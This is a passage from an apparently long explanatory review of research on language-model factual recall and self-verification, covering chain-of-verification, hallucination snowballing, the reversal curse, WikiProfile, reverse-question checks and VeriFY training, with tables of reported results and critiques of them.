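| Yes/no, from a fixed template | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Yes/no, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Open, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Hiding the draft helped with every type of question, raising precision from 0.15 to 0.22 for open questions. All the questions start from an item already on the list, so direction cannot explain the difference between the columns.

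Open questions did better than yes/no questions only when the model answered each one alone, probably because a draft that names the candidate answer makes an open question almost a yes/no question.

The differences are small, though. The joint version left only about 110 items across all 55 lists, so on lists of that length the gap between 0.19 and 0.22 is three or four items in total. The paper's counts of right and wrong items also imply a precision of 0.25 for the factored version, not 0.22, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

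Two exchanges with ChatGPT suggest that yes/no questions might do worse because they give the model a statement to agree with, which open questions don't. ChatGPT correctly gave Fumio Kishida's date of birth as 29 July 1957, but when asked whether he was born on 27 July, it said yes. It could also state that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Washington, but when asked whether he was born in Boston, it said yes and then named the Washington hospital where he was born. These are only anecdotes, but they resemble the bias towards accepting statements that Davidson and colleagues measured in GPT 5.4.

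### How much of the gain is deletion

A list can become more accurate just by getting shorter. On the 56 birthplace questions, the two-step version raised precision from 0.17 to 0.36, the best result of any version. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, a 77% drop, but the average number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38, a 36% drop.

Right names were almost three times as likely as wrong ones to survive the check. These survival rates are net figures, because the final list can also contain new names. But the final list averaged about one name per question, and nearly two in three of those names were wrong.

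Biographies lost less. The researchers scored them with FActScore, a tool that splits a text into short claims and reports the percentage that its sources support. The last two columns of the table multiply that percentage by the average number of claims, so they are approximate.

| Version | FActScore | Claims per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
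| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor-and-revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Factor-and-revise removed about half of the unsupported claims and only about one in twenty of the supported ones. Most of its advantage over the joint version came from the added comparison step, which raised the score by 7.7 points. Answering each question separately accounted for another 2.9 points.

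Comparing the claim with the answer requires no recall, because both are in the prompt by that stage. The model can check one against the other much as it would check a Sudoku grid against the rules. Llama 65B apparently left some of its own contradictions uncorrected until it was prompted to look for them.

The test closest to plain recall used 418 questions from MultiSpanQA, a set based on the same Google searches as the trivia questions of Song and colleagues. Each question has several short answers, such as Johannes Gutenberg and 1450 for who invented the first printing press and in what year. The model had no documents to consult.

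The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines precision with the share of expected answers that the model gave. F1 rose from 0.39 for the draft to 0.46 for the joint version and 0.48 for the factored one. Deleting answers from the draft cannot explain all of this gain, because the share of expected answers given also rose, from 0.38 to 0.46. The process must have added correct answers that were missing from the draft.

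This is a better result than Song and colleagues got by filtering answers to similar questions, perhaps because chain-of-verification can add new answers. But the joint version, in which the model can see its draft while verifying, already achieved seven of the nine points of improvement in F1, so hiding the draft accounts for little of the gain. Dhuliawala and colleagues also did not report what happens if the model simply answers the question a second time. Some of the improvement may have come from trying again, as with Gemma's second attempts at TriviaQA.

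### How earlier text misleads a checker

In training, a language model continues text from the data, but in use, the text it continues may also contain its own mistakes. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model may then invent false claims to support an earlier mistake, even though it rejects the same claims when asked about them separately.

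They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime. The second listed some flights and asked whether they connected two cities. The third asked whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified it. When the answer was wrong, the researchers took the false claim from the justification and asked the same model about it in a new session.

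| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims recognised | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |

On average, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. But a model can check a claimed factor by division and a claimed flight against the prompt, so only the senator questions depend on stored facts. GPT-4 scored lowest on these, at 74.3%. The 68.6% reported for ChatGPT on the same questions may be slightly too high, since the paper's count of 98 out of 153 is 64%.

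In one case, GPT-4 was asked whether any New Hampshire senator had attended the University of Pennsylvania. None had, but it answered "Yes" and named John P. Hale. When asked separately whether Hale's alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania, it answered no and correctly named Bowdoin College. Once the first answer had begun with "Yes", the natural continuation was a senator's name.

The separate question did not always help, because removing the earlier text cannot correct a mistake that the model also makes without it. GPT-4 also falsely claimed that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College. When GPT-4 was asked about this in a new session, it repeated the claim and added that he had graduated in 1917.

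Zhang and colleagues reported how often the models rejected false claims, but not how often the models wrongly rejected true ones, so a tendency to answer "No" could have raised the scores. ChatGPT's answers about Kishida and Kennedy suggest that it tended, if anything, to agree, but two examples are too few to be sure.

When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the senator questions, both models reasoned before answering and made no errors. The correct answer to every one of these questions was "No", so greater caution alone could have produced this result. Still, it suggests that many of the earlier errors came from committing to an answer before recalling any facts. Reasoning models should make this mistake less often, although an error early in their reasoning can still affect what follows.

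### Later sentences, more errors

If early errors cause later ones, the later parts of a long answer should be less accurate. Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, found this pattern in models including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. The share of supported claims was highest at the beginning of an answer, and later sentences contained more unsupported claims. This does not prove that earlier errors cause later ones, because biographies tend to open with well-known facts, such as a person's nationality and profession, and move on to more obscure ones. Systems that retrieved documents also became less accurate towards the end, though they were more accurate overall.

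Tu and colleagues also split the models' answers into single claims and had each model judge its own. In one version, they turned each claim into a question and an answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false. In another, they added the option "None of the above". With this option, ChatGPT changed its verdict from correct to incorrect on many of the supported claims but on almost none of the unsupported ones. The researchers consider the new version a better test of what a model knows because it lets the model express doubt. But it would be a worse filter, because it would throw out many more true claims and catch hardly any more false ones.

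*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measures the dependence between neighbouring claims more directly. It examines long answers from Qwen3 models of different sizes, using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion model, it was 1.71 times as likely, although this model made far fewer errors overall. After a supported claim, the next one was unsupported 74% of the time in the small model and 29% of the time in the large one. Multiplying these rates by the ratios above gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim.

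On one set of questions, the estimated share of unsupported claims rose from 63% at the start of an answer to about 72% at the end for the smallest Qwen3 model, and from 11% to about 28% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model's share grew more in proportion, but that model was still much more accurate at the end than the smallest was at the start. The paper's opening statement that bigger models are less reliable is therefore true only in this relative sense.

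Chakrabarti also reduced the errors by adjusting a model's word probabilities wherever they diverged sharply from those of a stronger model. This cut unsupported claims by 35% to 74%, which supports the idea that errors spread through an answer. But because the stronger model guided the correction, the experiment does not show that the weaker model could have corrected itself.

### Asking who wrote an invented paper

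The obvious way to check whether a model has invented a book or article is to ask it whether the title is real. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) compared asking this directly with asking who wrote the work, an indirect check. They took the indirect approach from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions to see whether their stories agree.

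Each model produced 1,000 titles on topics in computer science. The researchers labelled a title invented if an exact search on Bing found nothing. This method matched the judgment of human experts on at least 99 of 100 titles. By this standard, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and Llama 2 70B 66.2%.

For the direct check, the model answered three versions of the question ten times each, and the score was the share of "yes" answers. For the indirect check, the model listed the work's authors in three separate sessions, then estimated how much the lists overlapped. If the model remembers a real work, the lists should agree, but made-up authors will usually differ between sessions.

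For GPT-4, the indirect check did about as well as the best direct question, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.887. For ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, the indirect check did better than any direct question. Combining the two gave the best results in every model, which suggests that they draw on partly different information. Neither was much use in the smaller Llama models.

The indirect check failed when an invented title resembled a real one. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it gave the authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The answers agreed because the title triggered the same association each time. The check can also wrongly reject a real title, since a model may recognise the title without being able to recall who wrote it.

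Agrawal and colleagues argue that the errors they caught come from how a model generates text and not entirely from its training, because a model with the same weights could detect them. That fits their results, although a model needs less knowledge to detect that a title is unfamiliar than to produce a real one.

### Newer models

Asking current models about one fact at a time still elicits facts that they otherwise fail to use. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 on 2,925 questions without tools. Each question named two similar scientists and gave a description that could fit either, followed by a fact that ruled one out. The researchers also asked the models about the two relevant facts separately.

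The error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. Between 36% and 80% of the errors were on questions where the model had answered both separate questions correctly. It got both wrong in at most 5.5% of cases. The 80% figure is for Gemini, which made few errors. Claude at its low reasoning setting made 699 errors, and in 61% of them it had answered both separate questions correctly.

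More reasoning cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%, but it made little difference to GPT-5.2 or Gemini. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, most of the models made no errors, so they could evidently compare the facts when given them. Hu and colleagues suggest comparing a model's final answer with separately recalled facts, much as factor-and-revise does, but they did not test this.

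Tests of the full method on newer models are less encouraging. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tried chain-of-verification without tools on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-235B, and measured the error rate among answers that gave a definite value.

| Fact | Errors in first answers | Errors after chain-of-verification |
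|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | 18.8% |
| Space group (a crystal's type of symmetry) | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Formation energy | 31.3% | 29.5% |

Verification took four calls to the model instead of one and changed little. A simpler method, in which the model criticised and revised its own answer, did worse on formation energies, making 55 right answers wrong and correcting 35 wrong ones.

Polat and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge. The models made no errors on the formulas of well-known compounds but got 58% wrong for the most recent compounds, which included new drugs. When the researchers detected an error and supplied the correct value from a database, the models corrected 80% to 97% of the flagged mistakes.

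The form of the answer may also matter. The researchers graded a single value in each response, so there was no list to prune and less earlier text to mislead the model. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) cites a survey by Kamoi and colleagues that found self-correction without outside help had worked only where an answer splits naturally into parts. The paper's experiments used list questions from the same collection as the Wikipedia categories, but gave the model documents to consult. Improving the first prompt so that the model gave evidence and reasoning with its answer provided most of the benefit of checking with less computation. Checking each candidate separately then added a little more.

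A broader comparison, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), found mixed results. Averaged over several models, chain-of-verification raised accuracy by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, and lowered it by 1.4 points on a test of common sense. Each test used only about 100 questions, so these two changes could easily be due to chance. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 18.6% to 37.4%. But GPQA normally offers four options, so guessing would score 25%. The lower starting score suggests that some of the original errors came from how the models responded to the prompt, not from what they knew.

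## Asking the question in reverse: the reversal curse and WikiProfile

The question of where Hillary Clinton was born asked ChatGPT about her alone instead of a list of politicians, but it also reversed the direction of the original question. Researchers have studied the effect of direction separately and found that a model can reliably answer a question about a fact in one direction but fail completely when the question is reversed.

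### Invented celebrities and real ones

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. A model trained on "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B. They invented celebrities so that earlier training could not help. They stated 30 facts only with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another 30 only with the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They wrote each fact in 30 ways without changing the order, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the sentences, and asked about every fact in both directions.

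| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description, which is harder than giving a name.

A model could score zero and still have learned something if training had made the right name more likely but not the most likely. Berglund and colleagues checked this and found that the model gave the right name no more probability than a random name from the training sentences. Changing the size of the model, using many more facts, and adding other facts that appeared in both orders made no difference. Yet models could easily reverse a fact when the sentence was in the prompt, so they could evidently treat the two statements as equivalent, and the problem was in what they had learned from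 training.

In a test on real facts, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it gave the right parent 79% of the time. For the 1,573 child-parent pairs it got right, they then named the parent and asked for the child. GPT-4 succeeded on only 33% of these, even though one right answer in ten attempts was enough. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name him when asked for her son.

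Choosing the pairs this way favours the direction from child to parent. GPT-4's further training may also have made it reluctant to discuss people who are not famous. But Llama base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### Why a fact has a direction

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer". The model predicts each word from the words before it. When it reaches "Mary", it has already seen "Tom Cruise's mother", so training adjusts the weights to make Pfeiffer's name more likely after those words. The model also has to predict "Tom Cruise", but it does so before seeing the mother's name, so the sentence doesn't train it to get from the mother to the son.

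Berglund and colleagues call this kind of update "myopic". A link from Pfeiffer to Cruise would also be useful, since someone may later ask about her, but the update depends only on the prediction the model has just made. On this account, the sentence adds a link from Cruise to Pfeiffer and none in the other direction.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that when a simplified model is trained only on forward facts, the part of its weights that would store the reverse associations stays at zero. The model then has no basis for preferring the right answer to a reverse question.

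Real training text often states well-known facts in both orders, which hides the reversal curse. But most facts appear rarely, so Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that even training on the entire internet would not remove it. They also train models on reversed text, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and report much better results on reversal tasks.

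The training method matters too. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. A model that fills in blanks uses the words on both sides of a gap, so it sometimes has to predict the beginning of a sentence from its end.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested whether this is what helps. They trained models to restore hidden words in sentences about invented celebrities. BERT then answered 86.4% of the reverse questions correctly, and a version of Gemma 3 trained with a related method answered 45.0% correctly. When the researchers never hid the item that came first, accuracy fell to 0%. The models learned to produce the first item from the second only if training had sometimes required it.

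Even the successful models did not seem to store a single fact that they could use in both directions. Their internal activity for a fact and for its reverse stayed far apart, which suggests that they stored the two separately. The tests looked only for linear relationships, so they could have missed a more complicated connection.

### Ten questions about each fact

A model that fails a reverse question may not have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact but be unable to recall it when asked in that direction. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built WikiProfile to tell these cases apart. It contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, chosen to be hard to guess and not to change over time.

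One of the facts is that Bobby Paterson, a bassist, formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. The Wikipedia page names the band before the bassist, so the *direct* question asks for Paterson and the *reverse* question asks for the band. The model faces ten tasks about the fact:

- Two tasks give the model the original text up to the point where Paterson's name appears. In one it continues the sentence, and in the other it answers a question about the missing name.
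- Four open questions give none of the surrounding text. Two are direct and two are reverse, each pair in different wordings.
- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the open questions with four options each.

The model attempts each task eight times and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are right. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as *encoded* if the model passes at least one of the two tasks with the original text. They count it as *known* only if the model passes all four open questions. They tested 13 models with and without thinking, their term for reasoning before the answer, and collected about 4.5 million answers in total.

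The table gives results for six of the models, as percentages of all the facts. The last three columns divide up the encoded facts.

| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known only with reasoning | Not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
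| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded nearly all the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26% and 34% of them. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models had encoded far more facts but still failed to recall many of them.

Part of the gap between encoded and known facts comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one task, but as known only if it passes four. But even on the direct questions alone, GPT-5 failed to recall 17% of the facts it had encoded, so the definitions do not explain the whole gap.

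The original text also gives the model many cues before it has to name Paterson: the band's genre, its home city, the year it formed and the names of the other three founders. People recalled "chair" better when given the word they had studied it with, and the Wikipedia text may help in a similar way. A model that needs a paragraph of cues has stored something, but that is a weak form of knowledge, and few users would supply the paragraph.

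Facts from little-read pages were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of them but, without reasoning, recalled only 63.3% of the facts it had encoded. Rewording the question made no significant difference.

### Multiple choice and the missing direction

GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. The drop was much smaller than for invented celebrities, where reverse scores were near zero. This is probably because real facts can appear in training text in both orders.

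In multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model without the reverse association should fail in both formats, so the reversal curse on open questions must be a failure of recall.

The multiple-choice result does not settle this. A student who has learned Spanish vocabulary only by translating from Spanish into English may be unable to recall the Spanish word for "butterfly". Given four Spanish words, the same student can still pick *mariposa* by translating each one into English.

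A model can do the same with Love and Money. The open question gives Paterson's name but not the band's, so the model needs an association from the bassist to the band. The multiple-choice question includes the band's name, so the model can use the direct association, from the band to its bassist, and check that the bassist is Paterson. We should therefore expect a model that has stored the fact only in this direction to score well on multiple-choice questions.

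Some options may also be easy to eliminate. For the reverse question about Paterson, one of the three wrong options is Friends Again, which appears in the question as the band the other founders came from. A model choosing at random among four options would pass a question only about 3% of the time, but the scoring doesn't account for a model that eliminates the same wrong options every time.

The results show that these models have stored many facts they cannot produce in reverse, but not that the reverse association is in the weights. In the experiments on invented facts, the right name was no more likely than a random one and the two directions seemed to be stored separately, which suggests that the reverse association can be missing. This may not matter much for checking a claim, because either association can be enough when the user supplies both halves of the fact.

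### What reasoning recovers

Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5's recall of encoded facts by 12 points on direct questions and 19 points on reverse ones, narrowing the gap between them from 9 points to 2. The questions gave no answer options, so the model had to find the answer itself.

In models trained to reason, this recovered between 40% and 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not otherwise know. The effect is surprisingly large, given that the questions ask for single facts and leave nothing to work out. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations, using as an example the question of where the band Oasis played its first show (the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester).

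With reasoning, most of the models trained to reason gave right answers more consistently, which suggests that reasoning does more than vary the answers so that "the Boardwalk" sometimes turns up by luck. More variety alone would make a model more likely to give the right answer at least once over repeated attempts, but not to give it consistently. Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and reasoned only because they were prompted to, were more likely to be right at least once but became less consistent.

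The model may instead deduce the answer from other facts, for instance that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there often played early gigs at the Boardwalk. Deduction should also work when the fact itself is not encoded, but reasoning recovered at most 20% of such facts. This suggests that the model isn't deducing the answer, but doesn't prove it, because a model that never learned about the first gig may also lack the facts needed to deduce it.

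The researchers favour a third explanation, that reasoning helps a model reach a fact it has already stored. For reverse questions, it could do this by letting the model check candidates, much as the student does with the Spanish words. Asked which band played its first show at the Boardwalk, a reasoning model can list several Manchester bands and recall where each one first played, which is the easier direction. A match with the Boardwalk confirms the answer. WikiProfile does not test whether models use this method.

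### Extra computation and related facts

The experiments in *Thinking to Recall* test the mechanism more directly. Gekhman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answers more questions correctly when they replace its reasoning with the repeated sentence "Let me think." To check whether the model simply performs better in reasoning mode, whatever the text says, they also tried writing the sentence only once. This helped less than repeating it, so the extra computation must have contributed.

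In one example, the model had to say when the National Inventors Hall of Fame admitted Mary Engle Pennington. Without reasoning, it answered 2019. With reasoning, it restated the question, planned a web search it could not carry out, and gave the right year, 2018. Its reasoning contained no useful information about her. Long filler also produced the right year, but a single "Let me think." did not.

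Related facts also helped. When asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model gave a wrong name. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the prompt included that list without the statement that named the tenth king. When meaningless text of similar length replaced the list, it named the seventh king. Across the two sets of questions, the model also did much better with lists of real facts than with meaningless text, so the benefit did not come from length alone.

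Breaking questions into steps seems to matter less. About 10% of the SimpleQA questions were labeled as needing reasoning or several steps, and the researchers found no evidence that reasoning helped more on these than on the rest, though there were too few to rule out a modest difference.

A model can also recall related facts that are false, and its answer is then less likely to be right. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On SimpleQA, reasoning that contained only true facts led to a right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% when at least one fact was false. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about people and things, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

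Much of this difference could arise because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. When attempts at the same question are compared, those with false facts in their reasoning still do worse, but by much less than the overall figures suggest.

They also calculated that accuracy would rise from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions if a system kept only reasoning in which all the stated facts were true. Such a system would need web search to tell which facts were true, whereas a closed-book model would have to judge them from the same memory that produced them.

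Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning did not close the gap between verifying and producing facts. This is compatible with the WikiProfile result, because Davidson and colleagues compared different amounts of reasoning, while WikiProfile compared reasoning with none. Davidson and colleagues also asked for share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. Listing Nepal's first nine kings helps a model recall the tenth, but few related facts would help it recall a winning lottery number from 2002.

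### Training a model to search its memory

Developers usually train reasoning models on problems such as mathematics and programming, which may not teach them how best to recall facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) first added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models. Accuracy on two sets of trivia questions rose by an average of 0.8 points. Three of the four did slightly worse on mathematics with the same addition, presumably because they already reasoned well on such problems.

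They then trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers without constraining its reasoning. Its accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. The improvement partly carried over to Natural Questions, where accuracy rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. On SimpleQA, which has much more obscure questions, accuracy went from 3.5% to 4.1%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

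Training the same model to imitate its own successful reasoning raised its TriviaQA accuracy only to 63.8%, so training with rewards added something, though it is hard to say what. The reward-trained model's reasoning was only slightly longer and did not look better. When it succeeded where the original model had failed, it often stated the right answer earlier. Ma and Hewitt suggest that reasoning is useful for recall if it brings back the memory, whether or not it makes sense to a reader. But the model may also have learned which of its guesses are likely to be right.

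### Rebuilding the question from the answer

The two directions seem to use partly separate associations, so a reverse question can serve as a check. *InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) gives a model its own answer and has it reconstruct the question. If the answer is true, the reconstruction should resemble the original question.

Suppose a model is asked who wrote the novel *Clara Callan* and what year it came out. The right answer is Richard B. Wright, 2001. Given that author and year, a model that remembers the book should name *Clara Callan*. If the model had instead answered Margaret Atwood, 2000, the reverse question would be more likely to lead it to *The Blind Assassin*, which Atwood published that year. The titles don't match, so the check catches the mistake.

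The full method starts with a prompt containing a few example questions and answers. The check reverses each pair so that the answer comes first, adds the answer under test, and has the model write the question that should follow. The model repeats this five times with increasing randomness. A separate program turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scores how similar the reconstructed questions are to the original. An average similarity below 0.91 counts as a sign of a false answer.

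Yehuda and colleagues tested the method on the casts of 3,000 films, the authors and dates of 3,000 books, and the capitals of 181 countries. They compared it with SelfCheckGPT, which asks the original question several more times and looks for disagreement. The table gives the AUROC for films and books when each model checked its own answers.

| Model | Films, reverse check | Films, asking again | Books, reverse check | Books, asking again |
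|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.817 | 0.782 | 0.709 | 0.685 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.823 | 0.820 | 0.761 | 0.784 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.801 | 0.794 | 0.771 | 0.751 |

The reverse check was better in five of the six comparisons, but never by more than 0.035. Yehuda and colleagues report larger gains when all three models reconstructed the question together, which is no longer self-verification. These gains were clear for the Llama models' answers about films.

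The researchers attribute the advantage to models often repeating a mistake when asked the same question again. A reverse question avoids only some of these repetitions. Sometimes a model invented an answer and then reconstructed the original question from it. The model with the mistaken birthday could easily do this if it had learned the false link in both directions.

Partly false answers can also pass. If a model lists a film's cast correctly but adds one actor who was not in it, the correct names still identify the film. The film results also need some caution because the researchers counted a list as a hallucination if it overlapped with the database by less than 80%. Their reference answer for *Jumanji* has 26 names, so a short but accurate list would have counted as false.

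*CHORD* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, still uses the method as a point of comparison. For tasks such as writing code, where the answer doesn't reveal the exact request, CHORD's version has the model reconstruct the user's aim instead.

### A festival with many premieres

A reverse check works best when each answer belongs to only one question, as with capitals, but many facts are not like this. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" is not always a valid reversal of "A is B".

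One such fact in WikiProfile is that the film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. Suppose a model correctly names the festival and is then asked, "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" Several films may have premiered there. If the model names another of them, both of its answers are right, but the check rejects the first because the second names a different film.

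To avoid the ambiguity, Calderon and colleagues added the director and asked which film by Paola Cortellesi premiered there. This tests recall well but is a poor check of the festival, because each detail that makes the reverse question clearer also makes it depend less on the claim being checked. A model that had wrongly answered "Venice" would be asked which Cortellesi film premiered in Venice. Her name alone could lead it back to *There's Still Tomorrow*, and the check would accept the false answer.

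Good reverse questions can be hard to find. While building WikiProfile, the researchers dropped 31.5% of the facts at one stage because the direct and reverse questions did not form a valid pair or were too easy. They had already selected those facts for having a single clear answer to the direct question.

### A false alarm about Tom Cruise's mother

A reverse check can reject a true claim even when only one answer is possible. GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. It failed when asked to name her son, so a strict reverse check would have marked its correct first answer as a mistake.

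In the test on celebrities, GPT-4 had named the right parent in all 1,573 pairs, but it could name the child in only 33%. The check would therefore have rejected about two thirds of the correct answers.

Suppose a model answers 100 such questions and gets 60 right. If 33% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones pass the reverse check, about 20 right answers and 4 wrong ones pass. Of these 24 accepted answers, 83% are right, so passing the check is good evidence for a claim. But 40 of the 76 rejected answers are also right, so a system that deleted every rejected answer would discard more true claims than false ones.

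GPT-5 would do better. Its WikiProfile results imply that, without reasoning, it failed the reverse question for about 22% of the encoded facts it could recall directly. Reasoning before the reverse question should lower that figure, since it narrowed the gap between GPT-5's direct and reverse recall to 2 points or less.

Another option is to include both names in the question by asking whether Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The model can then use its association from the son to the mother, so weak recall in reverse matters less. But the question also states a claim, and many models accept false claims too readily.

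## Asking the question in other words: the VeriFY training method

Another way to check an answer is to ask the same question in different words. A model may recall a fact poorly when the question is reversed, and it may agree with a claim because the claim is stated. Rephrasing the question avoids both problems. Suppose a model names Toronto as Canada's capital but answers "Ottawa" when asked which city is the seat of Canada's government. At least one answer must be wrong, though the disagreement does not show which. If the model says Toronto both times, the answers agree but are both wrong.

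The two questions also have to mean the same thing. The capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam, but the government sits in The Hague, so a model asked first for the capital and then for the seat of government could answer both questions correctly and still appear to contradict itself.

### Repeated samples and cross-examination

The simplest check of this kind repeats the question word for word and samples the answers with some randomness. *SAC3* (2023) describes two ways it can fail. A model may give the same wrong answer every time, or its first answer may be right and the later, more random ones wrong, as happened with ChatGPT on a question about US senators.

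Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the repeated mistakes. They counted an error as self-consistent if a model's default answer and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent ones. A detector based on how much the answers varied had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores on self-consistent errors follow almost by definition, since the detector relies on variation and those answers don't vary. The results for P(True), which asks the model about the answer directly, are more informative. It still reached 0.68 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors in trivia, though only 0.53 to 0.66 in science questions.

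Asking varied questions can expose some mistakes that repeating the same question misses. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) borrowed cross-examination from the courtroom. One model acts as the examiner and questions another about a claim it has made. The same model can play both roles, with different prompts. In one example, the claim was that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to wear a beard. The examiner asked whether emperors commonly wore beards and whether any record showed Augustus with one. Both answers were no, so the examiner rejected the claim.

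When ChatGPT acted as both the examiner and the model being questioned on TriviaQA, it rejected 72% of its false claims, and 83% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking "Are you sure?" caught 18% of the false claims. When the examiner wrongly accepted a false claim, the model had usually given false answers during the questioning too. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the model then holds many false beliefs that are consistent with each other, so the examiner finds no contradiction.

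### From prompts to training

An examination took six or seven questions on average. VeriFY instead trains a model to question itself before it answers. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, built the training examples from TriviaQA questions in five steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, writes a probing question about the same fact.
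3. The first model answers the probing question without seeing its earlier answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the probing question and its answer in the prompt.
5. The larger model judges whether the first and revised answers agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer. If not, it ends with a statement that the model does not know.

In one example, the question is who was US president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared. The model first answers Dwight Eisenhower. When asked which US leader held office in the year the strip began, it answers Harry Truman, and it repeats this when it returns to the original question. Because its answers conflict, the model declines to answer at the end of the example, even though Truman is right.

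The researchers join the steps into one text and fine-tune the model on it, so that it learns to write the whole sequence. This makes step 3 less independent, because the model's first answer is already in the text above when it answers its own probing question. In chain-of-verification, models did better when they could not see their draft. The trained model also has to write probing questions without knowing the right answer, whereas Gemma 3 27B was given it.

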